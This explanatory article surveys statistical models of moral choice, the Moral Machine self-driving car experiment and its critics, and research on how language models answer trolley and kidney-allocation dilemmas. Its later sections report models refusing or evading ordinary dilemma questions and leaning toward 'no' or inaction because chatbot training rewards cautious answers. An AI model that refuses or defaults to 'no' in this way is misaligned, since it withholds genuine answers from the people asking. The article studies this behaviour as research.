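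This method is less accurate for people with unusual values. A woman who objects to pushing far more than her neighbours do will look more typical than she is until she has answered many questions. The people in a group also need to have similar values. Grouping people by country, for example, would move a Quaker's estimated weights towards those of compatriots who may share few of her moral views.

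### Letting the models vote

A car or a hospital needs one decision, even if its designers have a model of each citizen's preferences. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, proposed four steps: collect comparisons from many people, learn a model of each person's preferences, combine those models into a summary, and use the summary to choose when a dilemma arises. They intended the last step only for situations where every technical solution has failed and the law doesn't settle the matter.

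The researchers carried out the plan with 18,254,285 Moral Machine choices by 1,303,778 people. They gave each person a separate set of 23 weights, using a choice model similar to the Bradley–Terry formula but with the normal curve instead of the logistic one. A car could not evaluate 1.3 million models in a split second, so they averaged all the weights in advance. In an emergency, the system would choose the option that scored highest on the averaged weights.

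The designers proved a theorem connecting this method to voting. If an electorate's rankings of the options follow the summary model, then for any two options, a ranking that puts the higher-scoring one first is at least as common as the same ranking with the two swapped. The highest-scoring option therefore wins, or ties for first place, under every voting rule that treats all voters alike, treats all options alike and never penalises an option for gaining support. Most familiar rules meet these conditions, so the designers don't have to choose between them.

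The theorem concerns the summary, which might misrepresent the individual models. Noothigattu and colleagues therefore compared the summary's choices with the estimated results of a vote among those models. They matched in 98.2% of test cases with two options and 95.1% of cases with ten.

These high figures show that averaging preserved what the individual models would have chosen, not that the system predicted people's answers 98% of the time. The individual models may have been poor. In a simulation with 20 features and known preferences, 30 comparisons per voter identified the right winner among five options only 74.6% of the time, and 100 comparisons raised this to 88.2%. Moral Machine visitors answered about 14 questions each, and the model had 23 features. The researchers acknowledged this weakness and suggested hierarchical models as a remedy. They also described a related project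 on distributing donated food, in which many participants made as many as 100 comparisons and the models predicted their choices with roughly 90% accuracy.

*Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, 2023) found that when a population is split into a majority and a minority, averaging also lets the minority win less than its proportionate share of disputes, even if everyone answers honestly. Suppose 70% of people care only about one feature and 30% care equally strongly about a different one, and the options vary randomly in both. When the groups disagree, the averaged weights favour the minority only about 26% of the time. The shortfall grows as the groups' priorities become more opposed. If people instead misreport their preferences to influence the average, there may be no stable outcome, and where there is one, the majority wins every dispute.

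A system can avoid averaging by keeping the individual models and applying a voting rule to the preferences they predict, an approach called virtual democracy. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) describes a small experiment of this kind with Moral Machine data, using rules intended to give groups a fair share of a long series of decisions. This is more promising for allocating food or kidneys, where the same system makes thousands of choices, than for Footbridge. A minority that objects to pushing people off bridges is unlikely to be satisfied by a system that still does so in 70% of cases.

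### Finding the missing features

In all of these models, a researcher chooses the features. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, used a neural network to discover which features the researcher had left out. A neural network can learn complicated patterns without anyone specifying them, but its thousands of internal numbers are hard to interpret. The researchers trained one on most of 15.2 million Moral Machine choices between two groups of pedestrians. They also fitted several simple choice models and compared how often each predicted an answer correctly.

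| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Two rules only: penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally | 63.0% |
| A weight for each type of character | 71.9% |
| Characters and the two rules | 75.6% |
| The same, after four rounds of added features | 76.8% |
| Neural network | 76.8% |
| Majority answer to each dilemma | 80.4% |

Agrawal and colleagues called the characters-only model "Utilitarian", though it allows a doctor's life to count for more than a homeless person's, which utilitarians would reject. Adding rules improved the model, so people were responding to more than who would die. Because this data set varied the number and kinds of victims, it can separate the value people place on a life from their dislike of swerving, which the three trolley cases cannot do. But it includes no cases of pushing someone, so a model cannot learn from it how much weight to give pushing.

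To improve the simple model, Agrawal and colleagues looked for cases in which it disagreed with the network rather than with the raw data, because many of a model's largest errors in a huge data set are flukes. In one dilemma, over 99% of 649 people apparently chose to kill four humans instead of a dog and three cats. The simple model had predicted about 12%, and the network predicted 17%. In 44 similar dilemmas, between 11% and 26% of people chose to kill the humans, so the 99% result was almost certainly noise.

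Many of the largest disagreements involved a person crossing illegally and an animal crossing legally. The simple model added a penalty for the illegal crossing to a penalty for swerving, and the total outweighed the difference in value between the person and the animal. It therefore predicted that respondents would save the animal, but most saved the person. The researchers added a rule that humans come before animals, refitted the model and looked for further disagreements. They found that the new rule worked badly for criminals, and that people excused children for crossing illegally unless an adult was with them. New experiments supported both findings. Participants saved criminals over a dog 11% to 28% less often than they saved other people.

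By the end, the readable model was as accurate as the network. The 80.4% in the last row comes from predicting the most common answer to each dilemma, counted from the same answers being predicted, so it is probably a little too high as a target for new data. It is a ceiling only for models that make the same prediction for everyone. A model with separate weights for each person could exceed it by predicting who will disagree with the majority.

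The network was useful because the data set was enormous. With small samples it did worse than the simple models. Nobody has 15 million answers to Footbridge and its variants, so researchers who study pushing still have to think of most of the features themselves.

### Newer models

The Bradley–Terry formula is still widely used, including to train language models on people's preferences, but researchers have been changing its inputs. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025) starts from the shortcuts that people report using when they choose between kidney patients. Some people care whether a patient has any dependent children but not how many. A fixed weight per child can't represent this. Any weight that favours a patient with one child over a patient with none will favour a patient with four over a patient with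 one even more strongly, although these people would see no difference.

The model from Cousins and colleagues first learns a rule for each feature, which might ignore the feature, apply a threshold or give less and less credit for each additional unit. The rule for one feature can depend on the value of another. The model then combines the results, either with the Bradley–Terry formula or in a simpler way, such as counting how many features favour each patient. On kidney decisions, they found it at least as accurate as earlier models. A person can also read the learned rules and say whether they are right.

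A more flexible model would also help with Footbridge. If each life has a fixed positive weight, enough lives will outweigh any finite penalty for pushing, so the simple formula can't represent someone who would never push the man, however many people it would save. A rule that first checks for a push, and counts lives only if there isn't one, can represent that person.

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) removes the need to describe every option by hand. Its options are pieces of text from a data set of more than 200,000 comparisons made by over 3,000 people in five countries. A language model converts each text into numbers, and the method reduces the differences between texts to 15 dimensions that people can interpret. It then fits a separate set of Bradley–Terry weights for each of 2,387 participants. A similar method could start from the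 full story of Footbridge instead of a row in a table, but it would still miss any concern that none of the dimensions captured.

In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) question whether a single score can represent a person's values. In their model, a person has several priorities, such as saving the most people and protecting family, which can conflict with no settled way to trade them off. They prove that Bradley–Terry and similar models are a special case, in which all considerations add up to one score and indecision is only random variation. In these special-case models, a choice between one's mother and a thousand strangers might get a score near 0, as might a choice between an old sandwich and a plastic bag. The formula would predict even odds for both, though the person is torn in the first case and indifferent in the second.

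Some evidence suggests that scores near 0 reflect difficulty. Moral Machine respondents in the United States took longer to answer dilemmas for which Kim's model gave probabilities close to 50%. In the kidney study, participants were also more likely to change their answers to comparisons with scores close to 0. Both results are more likely if people are torn than if they don't care, but neither shows whether a particular respondent was torn or indifferent.

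Flanigan and Si tested whether it helps to let people report that they can't decide. In simulations, a program that could use such reports needed considerably fewer questions to learn someone's preferences. When simulated people had to choose and settled their indecision in a way that didn't match the program's assumptions, it learned less accurately, by a lot on some measures and a little on others. Real respondents might also say "undecided" to avoid an unpleasant question, which would make their reports less informative than the simulated ones.

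## What did the self-driving car dilemmas show?

Several models of moral choice have learned from the Moral Machine's dilemmas about self-driving cars. The website's designers also had a more practical aim: they wanted to tell governments and manufacturers what the public expects a car to do when it can't avoid killing someone.

### Forty million decisions

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.6 million decisions by 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories. In each dilemma, a self-driving car's brakes have failed, and two pictures show the possible outcomes. The car either stays on course and kills one group or swerves and kills another. Each group has one to five members, chosen from 20 characters including a doctor, a homeless person, a baby in a stroller and a cat. Participants click on the outcome they prefer.

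Each session had 13 dilemmas, which varied nine attributes in all. Twelve focused on species, number, age, gender, fitness or social status, with two dilemmas for each, and the last was entirely random. In every dilemma, a program also chose at random which group would die if the car stayed on course, whether one group was inside the car, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally.

Because chance decided these details, the researchers could estimate an attribute's effect by subtraction. For age, they subtracted the proportion of older groups that visitors spared from the proportion of younger groups they spared, and got 0.49. The car's course could not explain this difference, because younger and older groups were equally likely to be in its path. Every age dilemma set a younger group against an older one, so the two proportions add up to 1, and visitors must have spared the younger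 group about 75% of the time. The effect for staying on course was only 0.06, so visitors chose that option about 53% of the time.

Visitors most strongly preferred to spare humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. They also favoured pedestrians who were crossing legally and, less strongly, women, athletes and executives.

The size of these effects depends partly on which comparisons the site offered. Awad and colleagues expected that giving equal weight to dilemmas with similar groups on both sides, such as men against men, would halve the effects of species, age, gender, fitness and status. They expected the effect of number to stay the same and so overtake that of species. The 0.49 for age therefore describes how people chose in these dilemmas and isn't a fixed measure of how much more they value the young.

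The researchers also grouped 130 countries by their answers and found three clusters. The Western cluster includes North America and much of Europe, the Eastern one includes Japan, Indonesia and Pakistan, and the Southern one consists mainly of Latin America and places with French influence. The preference for the young was weaker in the East, and the preference for humans over pets was weaker in the South. People in countries with more economic inequality favoured high-status characters more, and people in richer countries with stronger institutions were less willing to spare jaywalkers.

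Awad and colleagues take these patterns as a sign that the data are reliable, even though visitors chose to take part. Careless clicking would be unlikely to reproduce known cultural divisions. But the patterns could be real even if the overall percentages were wrong, because young men who like technology may differ from their neighbours in similar ways everywhere. About 70% of the visitors were male. When the researchers reweighted the American answers to match the population's age, sex, income and education, the strongest effects changed little. This correction assumes that people who visit such a website answer like people of the same age, sex, income and education who don't.

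### What if people could choose equal treatment?

Visitors to the Moral Machine had to choose one group or the other, and could not say that a car should ignore gender or age. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested whether this restriction affected answers in a study of 2,352 people in the United States and Britain. About half had to choose which group a car should kill, and their answers closely matched the Moral Machine's. The rest could also choose to "treat the lives" of the two groups equally, and most of them did so on each question except whether to save more people or fewer.

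A forced choice can hide a preference for equal treatment. Among people who had to choose between saving men and saving women, 87.7% chose women, but of those who could also choose equal treatment, 97.9% did. These figures are compatible because someone who thinks gender should not count may still lean slightly towards saving the woman, and a forced choice records only the direction of that lean. Bigman and Gray ask readers to imagine a version in which visitors had to choose between Black and white people. The totals might reveal a racial bias, but this wouldn't mean that people wanted cars to discriminate by race.

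In a 2020 reply, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues objected that the wording made the third option too attractive because only the first two mentioned killing. They argued that an equally accurate version would have the car "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". Bigman and Gray had already tried a less flattering wording, in which the car decides whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Equal treatment remained popular, but its share fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions.

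In *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025) made the third option even more concrete. They offered 102 people a specific rule that ignores personal features: stay on course, choose at random, or alternate between the two kinds of victim.

| Third option | Chose it for gender | Chose it for age |
|---|---|---|
| Treat both groups equally (Bigman and Gray) | 97.9% | 77.3% |
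| Decide without considering personal features (Bigman and Gray) | 92.6% | 61.1% |
| Follow a specific impartial rule (Paulo and colleagues) | 89.5% | 41.2% |

The studies used different samples, and the last one was small, so wording may not explain all of the differences. A large majority wanted the car to ignore gender in all three versions, but the majority view on age differed between versions. These results are good evidence that people don't want cars to favour women, but much weaker evidence about whether they want cars to favour children.

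Awad and colleagues also had unpublished answers from 585,531 visitors who set a slider for each attribute, where the midpoint meant equal treatment. The most common setting was equal treatment for gender, fitness and social status, but not for age, number, species or obeying the law. Only social status showed a clear gap between what visitors chose in the dilemmas and what they said they wanted. But each slider started at an estimate based on the visitor's earlier choices, which may have pulled the final settings towards those choices.

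### Opinion and moral truth

LaCroix (2022), in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, argues against using the answers as a benchmark, which in machine learning means a data set and a method for scoring systems on it. A benchmark for image recognition pairs each photograph with a correct label. If researchers score a car's software by how often it agrees with most visitors, they treat the majority's choice as the correct label. Even with better questions, the score would show how well the software matches public opinion, not how ethical it is.

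LaCroix thinks this misuses the dilemmas. He says philosophers compare cases to reach a conditional conclusion, that if you have certain intuitions, a certain principle would explain them. He also says moral dilemmas are designed to have no right answer, which goes too far, since Thomson and Kamm argued at length about which answers are right. But his objection doesn't depend on that claim, because a majority can be wrong even if every dilemma has a right answer.

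Someone who denies that there are moral facts might reply that public acceptance is the best standard available. LaCroix agrees that a survey would then be the right tool, but insists that researchers should say they are measuring acceptance. Otherwise a company could call its car "ethical" because the car does what an average respondent would want.

The strongest defence of the Moral Machine treats it as an opinion poll. Awad and colleagues say that policymakers need not follow public opinion but should know what it is. A government that refuses to give children priority will have to explain why, and should expect anger when a car kills a child. People who dislike the rules may also refuse to buy the cars or accept them on the road, which could delay a technology that might save lives. LaCroix's objection does not refute this defence, although Awad and colleagues also look forward to machines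 that "unerringly follow" the moral preferences a community settles on.

Asking people whom a car should save may not predict what would anger them, though. According to Paulo and colleagues, Julian De Freitas and Mina Cikara found that people were outraged by cars programmed to kill members of a particular social group, even a group they would not have favoured. A car that deliberately killed the old to save the young might therefore anger some of the people who chose to save the young in a poll.

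### Would a real car face these choices?

In the Moral Machine, the car has exact information about who is on the road and who will die. Awad and colleagues acknowledge that this is technologically unrealistic, but say they needed such assumptions to keep the project manageable. The car's brakes have also failed, so it cannot stop. Davnall (2020), in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem*, argues from research on how vehicles move that a real car's best option in all such situations would be the most effective emergency stop it can make.

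For a self-driving car, recognising people may be harder than choosing between them. In 2018, a self-driving car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a street in Tempe, Arizona. LaCroix recounts that the car's software alternately classified her as a vehicle, a person and another object, and that it made no allowance for jaywalkers. A ranking of whose lives to save would not have helped her, because the software did not consistently classify her as a person.

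*Of trolleys and self-driving cars* (Königs, 2022) brings together other differences pointed out by philosophers including Johannes Himmelreich, Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids. The bystander in Switch decides alone, within seconds and in no personal danger, and the story leaves out legal responsibility. Engineers, lawyers and politicians decide in advance how a car will behave, and their decision applies to many crashes. The car's passengers may be among the victims, and somebody has to be held responsible for the result. The outcome also depends on what other road users do, which nobody can predict with certainty.

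Himmelreich thinks extreme cases distract from harder questions about everyday driving. A car approaching a crosswalk with a limited view could slow down a little or a lot. Slowing down more protects pedestrians but delays other people, and the policy affects a whole city. Himmelreich therefore wants societies to settle such questions collectively by balancing competing interests, instead of looking for the morally correct answer to a dilemma.

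The psychologist Julian De Freitas and his colleagues go further, arguing in *Doubting Driverless Dilemmas* that the dilemmas are too contrived to be useful and should not inform engineering or policy at all. *From driverless dilemmas to more practical commonsense tests for automated vehicles* (De Freitas, Censi and colleagues, 2021) proposes testing ordinary driving instead. When a person passes a driving test, we assume they have enough common sense to handle situations the test didn't cover, but De Freitas and colleagues think we should not assume this of a car. According to Inside Autonomous Vehicles, they want cars to drive in a way that is safe, predictable, reasonable, uniform, comfortable and explainable.

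These objections show that engineers can't learn most of what they need to know from the dilemmas. The dilemmas may still be relevant to some decisions about a car, since even a car that drives well will sometimes have to put one person at risk to protect another.

### General judgments instead of verdicts on cases

Königs agrees that we usually can't copy the verdict on a trolley case to a car crash, because too much else differs. But he thinks a sound principle from the trolley literature would still apply. If trolley cases had shown that intending harm is worse than merely foreseeing it, this would presumably matter in car crashes too, along with risk and responsibility.

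Königs doubts that the cases have shown anything of the kind. After decades of work, philosophers have not agreed on a principle that fits the common verdicts, and he suspects that any principle that did fit would look arbitrary. He relies especially on Greene's finding that people object less to dropping the man through a trapdoor than to pushing him. Königs concludes that intuitions about trolley cases are unreliable, and that we should also distrust intuitions about car dilemmas because the two kinds of case are so similar. He therefore doubts that the Moral Machine's results have much moral relevance.

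Königs would start from more general judgments. Some are uncontroversial, such as that killing fewer people is better than killing more, that a human life matters more than an animal's, and that killing is worse than injuring. Others need more argument. He finds it plausible, for example, that people in cars should not shift risk onto cyclists and pedestrians, who have chosen less dangerous ways to travel. He also thinks it is worse to kill someone sitting at a pavement café than someone taking part in traffic.

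One objection is that general judgments may come from intuitions about many cases. Königs replies that trolley and car dilemmas would make up only a tiny share of those cases, so a few bad intuitions would barely affect the general judgments. He also argues that more realistic car dilemmas would not produce better intuitions, because realism adds risk and uncertainty, which people handle badly.

Königs's argument is weaker for cars than for Footbridge, because nobody in the Moral Machine's dilemmas pushes anyone. His advice would also keep some of the results, because visitors preferred to save more people, and to save humans over animals, which fits his general judgments. Bigman and Gray asked about general rules for cars, which is closer to what Königs wants and avoids some of the problems with asking about cases, but the answers about age still changed with the wording.

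### What regulators and engineers did

Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving published its rules in 2017, before the Moral Machine's results appeared. As Awad and colleagues describe them, rule 7 puts human life above animal life, as most Moral Machine visitors did. Rule 9 prohibits distinguishing between victims by personal features such as age, which conflicts with the visitors' preference for the young. Rule 9 also leaves open whether a car may sacrifice a few people to save more, but prohibits those who create traffic risks from sacrificing people who are not involved. In 2021, Germany added the ban on weighing personal features to its road traffic law.

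Manufacturers can easily comply with the ban. Bigman and Gray point out that a car treats men and women equally if it ignores gender or can't detect it. In their last study, 89.9% of 993 Americans preferred a car that considered only features of the situation, such as the number of people, to one that also considered who those people were.

A car that ignores personal features still has to distribute risk. When it passes a cyclist, moving further away protects the cyclist but may bring its passengers closer to oncoming traffic. In *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, Krügel and Uhl (2022) argue that cars distribute risk like this all the time, whether or not anyone deliberately programmed them to, and that "hitting the brakes" does not avoid the ethical questions.

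Engineers can make these decisions explicit by having the car's planning software estimate each person's risk on every path the car could take. Suppose one path gives each of two pedestrians a 1% chance of dying, and another gives one cyclist a 2% chance. Both lead to 0.02 expected deaths, so software that only minimises deaths would rate them equally. Software that also protects whoever is worst off would choose the first path, because nobody on it faces more than a 1% risk. In 2023, Maximilian Geisslinger and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich published a planner that weighs considerations like these. The planner's designers can't use the Moral Machine's answers to decide how much weight to give the worst-off person, because everyone the car hit in those dilemmas was certain to die.

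Reducing risk can also mean breaking the law. *Ethics of automated vehicles* (Reed, Leiman and colleagues, 2021) examines what it would take to let automated vehicles exceed the speed limit or mount the pavement when this makes the road safer. Visitors to the Moral Machine judged pedestrians who broke traffic rules, but were never asked whether the car should break them.

By 2025, driverless taxis were carrying passengers in several American and Chinese cities, and researchers still disagreed about whether public preferences should shape the rules for crashes. Paulo and colleagues pointed out that a ban on using personal features leaves open whether a car should hit a man or a woman. Of the impartial rules, their participants accepted staying on course most often (76%), followed by choosing at random (67%) and alternating (61%). But staying on course could kill both a mother and her child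 when swerving left or right would save one of them. For such cases, Paulo and colleagues suggest combining rules, so that the car first rules out the path that kills both people and then chooses at random between the other two.

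## What do language models do with these dilemmas?

A language model such as ChatGPT learns about morality through two stages of training, not from a table of cases. Developers first train it to predict text, including novels, advice columns and philosophy papers about trolleys. They then train it on people's feedback about its responses. Both stages expose it to people's moral judgments, so comparing its answers with people's shows which patterns in those judgments the training preserved and which it distorted.

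Some early researchers trained models specifically to make moral judgments. In 2021, Liwei Jiang and colleagues presented Delphi, a system that judged situations described in ordinary language. General-purpose chatbots now answer the same kinds of question, although moral judgment is only a small part of what their developers train them for.

### Switch and Footbridge

Even older models accepted impersonal sacrifices, as in Switch, more readily than personal ones, as in Footbridge. *A moral Turing test* found this pattern in both 30 people and two versions of GPT-3.5, using dilemmas from Greene's research.

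Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2025), in *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, asked whether models that reason more give more consequentialist answers. They put each dilemma 1,000 times to GPT-4o and to o1-mini, which OpenAI designed to reason before responding. GPT-4o answered yes to Switch 41.5% of the time and never to Footbridge. The o1-mini model answered yes to Switch 99.2% of the time and to Footbridge 40.1% of the time, and it declined to answer Footbridge 33.1% of the time.

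Those prompts named the dilemma without describing it and asked "Should I pull the lever?" or "Should I push the person off the bridge?" In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, Himmelreich (2026) tried other wordings on four OpenAI models, 100 times each. One version described the case in full, and another asked whether the act was morally permissible. The table shows how often each model answered yes.

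| Model | Switch: original | Switch: described | Switch: "permissible" | Footbridge: original | Footbridge: described | Footbridge: "permissible" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14% | 100% | 99% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 100% | 100% | 7% | 0% | 92% |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 2% | 71% | 53% |
| o3 (reasoning) | 86% | 94% | 97% | 5% | 43% | 9% |

A model doesn't need to reason at length to accept Switch. GPT-4o's low score on the original wording came mainly from evasions and refusals, which disappeared when the wording changed. For Footbridge, the reasoning models approved more often when given a full description, but their answers depended heavily on the wording.

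GPT-4o-mini called the push permissible 92% of the time, but never answered that the user should push when the prompt described the case. A person could consistently hold both views. However, GPT-4o-mini also answered yes to a version of Switch in which Himmelreich reversed the meanings of "yes" and "no", so its answers may not express any view about trolleys.

GPT-4o's answers also varied by date. It answered yes to the original Switch question 30% of the time on 5 March 2026 and 14% nine days later, with the same model version and prompt. Himmelreich suspects that OpenAI had changed the safety filters or other software around the model. Individual people also change their answers within a week, but in this case GPT-4o's average changed.

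When given a full description, GPT-4o accepted Switch every time and never accepted Footbridge. That is the most common pattern among philosophers, but only about half of those who took a side on both cases share it, so the model's answers don't reflect how much philosophers disagree.

Models can also give reasons that most people can't. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) compared five models, which disagreed about Footbridge. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected the push, saying that it uses the stranger as a mere means, and contrasted this with redirecting an existing threat. Thomson discussed both ideas in 1985, and her arguments probably appear often in the training text, so the explanation is poor evidence that the model would apply the same principle to a case nobody has written about.

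### Doing nothing and answering "no"

As with people, a model's refusal to push the man may reflect only a preference for inaction. It may also reflect a bias toward answering "no".

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) found both preferences in *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*. They first compared 285 Americans with GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 on 22 dilemmas. The models favoured inaction more strongly than people did. Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* that this happened whether or not acting meant breaking a moral rule, so respect for rules can't explain it.

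A second study, with 474 people, reworded the dilemmas so that "yes" and "no" swapped meanings. Most models leaned towards "no" with either wording. A third study, with 491 people, used everyday dilemmas from Reddit. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that the gap between the two wordings averaged 4.6 percentage points for people and ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 for the models.

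The last study compared versions of Llama 3.1 to find the source of the biases. The model showed neither bias before its developers trained it to be a chatbot, and both afterwards. Centaur, a version trained on data from psychology experiments, showed neither. In this model, at least, the biases seem to have come from the chatbot training, which was meant to make it behave well. One plausible reason is that people usually judge one response at a time. Each cautious "no" may look sensible by itself, and a rater who never sees the reversed question won't notice the contradiction.

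In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 218 pairs of scenarios. In one pair, a driver has hit a deer, which is lying in the road in pain. In the first version, a friend will put the deer down only if the driver says so, and the model is asked whether the driver should. In the second, the friend will do it unless the driver objects, and the model is asked whether the driver should object. Answering no to both questions leaves the deer alive in the first version and dead in the second. The share of pairs in which a model answered no to both ranged from 6% for GPT-4o to 55% for a small version of Google's Gemma. It was 18% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 12% for Grok 4.3. Lee and colleagues had selected scenarios on which simulated philosophers disagreed, and the rates were about half as high in random samples from the larger pool.

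Two refusals aren't always a mistake, though, because someone might think that she shouldn't order the killing and also that she has no right to stop her friend. That reasoning doesn't justify a model changing its answer when only the meaning of "yes" changes.

Correcting for inaction can also lead models to intervene too often. Gemini 2.0 Flash answered no to both questions in only 6% of pairs but yes to both in 23%. Asking models to state a moral principle before answering led them to refuse in both cases less often on average, but also to intervene in both more often.

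### Which word, and where on the page?

*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) tested ten newer models: Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5; GPT-5.4-mini, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6-Luna; and two Gemini 3-series models. Across 1.35 million trials on 20 dilemmas, Huang varied whether the question asked if the model approved of an act or opposed it, which answer came first, and whether the answers were "yes" and "no" or neutral labels such as A and B. Every model showed at least one bias in every setting tested.

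The largest gap was in Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning turned off. The model was about 91 percentage points less likely to choose the course of action with the better overall outcome when "yes" meant choosing it than when "no" did. Most of this gap came from a bias towards the word "no", and the rest from a bias towards whichever option came last. The exact figure is uncertain because some of the planned comparisons were incomplete. Turning on reasoning reduced the gap by about 70 points.

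With neutral labels, GPT-5.6-Luna strongly favoured the affirmative verdict, whichever label stood for it and wherever it appeared. This preference measured 0.42 on a scale where 1 is the maximum. Many evaluations reverse the question and compare the answers. That check would have missed the preference, because the gap was only 8 points.

Huang addressed this by letting the models state their decisions in their own words and having other models classify the statements. Two families of classifier agreed on 99.3% of the statements, and the decisions largely matched numerical ratings that the same models had given separately (median correlation 0.87). Much of the apparent inconsistency therefore came from the answer format. The models' underlying tendencies were fairly stable, though not necessarily like those of humans.

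### Car dilemmas in many languages

The language of the prompt also complicates comparisons with the Moral Machine. *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (Jin et al., 2024) tested 19 models on Moral Machine dilemmas in more than 100 languages and compared the results with 40 million human answers. Most models did not match people closely, but the match was about as good in languages with little training text as in widely used ones. *Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences* (2024) found that a model's preferences changed with the language of the prompt. Both findings can be true because a model can differ from people by the same amount in two languages but in different directions.

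*Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* extended the comparison to 52 models. Large models came fairly close to human averages, but newer versions were not reliably closer than older ones. Pfeffer and colleagues describe an earlier study by Kazuhiro Takemoto in which most models favored the same choices as people, such as saving humans over pets, but did so more rigidly.

Oh and Demberg (2025) found in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* that renaming the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could change models' answers. They concluded that earlier findings about models' moral judgments cannot be upheld. That seems right for any result that depends on one format, but a preference that stays the same when the order, labels and wording change deserves more trust.

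### Who gets the kidney?

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) asked nine models to choose between patients in cases that earlier researchers had given to people. In one set of 14 choices, 17.3% of people's answers went against the majority, compared with 0.2% to 6.2% of the models' answers.

This comparison is somewhat unfair because it sets many people against one model asked 60 times. A single person who faces the same kidney choice repeatedly also tends to give the same answer. Dickerson and colleagues reply that a hospital using one model would get that model's answer for every patient, so the hospital's decisions would no longer reflect the public's disagreement.

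The models also combined the facts differently from people. In another experiment, patients were 30 or 70 years old, drank rarely or heavily, and were healthy or had skin cancer in remission. The 289 human participants generally gave age the most weight, but a younger patient's heavy drinking and cancer together could outweigh it. Two DeepSeek models chose the younger patient regardless of drinking or cancer. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 always chose the lighter drinker. A choice model would produce such answers only if it gave one trait more weight than all the others combined.

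Models agreed with people when every fact favored the same patient, and usually over 90% of people chose that patient. Models often disagreed with the majority when some facts favored one patient and some the other. They rarely chose the option to flip a coin, which people chose much more often. Replacing the coin flip with "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information" did not make the models much less decisive.

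Dickerson and colleagues then trained four smaller models on 30 decisions from each of 132 people and tested them on each person's next ten. Training raised the accuracy of the best model, Qwen-3-14B, from 58% to 77%, about the same as a simple decision tree's. When the data included coin flips, the models learned to flip coins too, but mostly on the wrong decisions. In more than 60% of the cases where they flipped a coin, the person had made a choice, and they missed more than three quarters of the cases where the person had flipped.

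### Training preferences into a model

Nobody knows exactly what preferences, if any, ordinary training gives a model. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, chose the preferences first. They made two versions of GPT-4o, each trained on 400 worked examples of a game in which two players can cooperate or betray each other. Each example showed the choice that maximised this score:

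(1 − κ) × own expected payoff + κ × own payoff if the other player acted the same way

κ was 0 for the self-interested version and 0.5 for the moral version, a value that gives equal weight to the Kantian question of what would happen if everyone acted this way.

Neither version's training included car dilemmas. Lu and colleagues asked both whether a car should swerve and kill its one passenger to save ten pedestrians. They also asked how willing each would be to buy a car that saves the most lives, even if that means killing its two passengers, the buyer and either a relative or a coworker.

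| Respondent | Swerving is the moral choice | Would buy, with relative (0–100) | Would buy, with coworker (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 74–79% | 27 | 37 |
| Original GPT-4o | 100% | 66 | 71 |
| Self-interested version | 100% | 20 | 88 |
| Moral version | 100% | 66 | 67 |

All three models gave the same moral verdict, so it could not show which preferences Lu and colleagues had trained into them. The questions about buying a car did separate the self-interested model from the other two. With a relative aboard, its willingness to buy a car that always protects the passengers was 0. This is not what its label would suggest, since such a car would protect the buyer too.

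The researchers also tried to estimate κ from how the models played the games. They got 0.41 for the moral version, reasonably close to the intended 0.5. For the self-interested version they got 0.17, which is further from the intended 0 than the original GPT-4o's 0.05. This is a reason for caution when inferring values from a model's choices, since the estimate moved away from the value the training was meant to instil.

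### What is a match with people worth?

A model can match people's average answer without having anything like their values. A program that randomly answered yes to Footbridge 51% of the time would match the average across 42 countries, but would agree with a randomly chosen respondent only about half the time. Predicting each person's answer would be better evidence of shared values, though the model could still be relying on something the person doesn't care about.

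Suppose a woman refuses to push the man because she wants to protect him, and a chatbot gives the same answer because its training favours inaction. If the man were already falling, she would grab his arm, but the chatbot might again recommend doing nothing. So their agreement about Footbridge would be a poor guide to what the chatbot would do on her behalf.

A match is more useful for predicting what people will answer. Researchers could use a model that has predicted earlier surveys well to try out wordings or find cases likely to divide people, then put the best ones to human respondents. Developers can also check a model against judgments that nearly everyone shares. Passing such a test proves little, but developers can use a failure to decide what to investigate. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to favour kidney patients with fewer dependents, while most people favoured those with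 more, and anyone planning to use it for such decisions would want to know why.

These comparisons need human answers that models haven't influenced. A chatbot's advice can change what people say about Switch and Footbridge, so a closer match between human and model answers in future could mean that people have moved towards the models.

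## What can no number of answers reveal?

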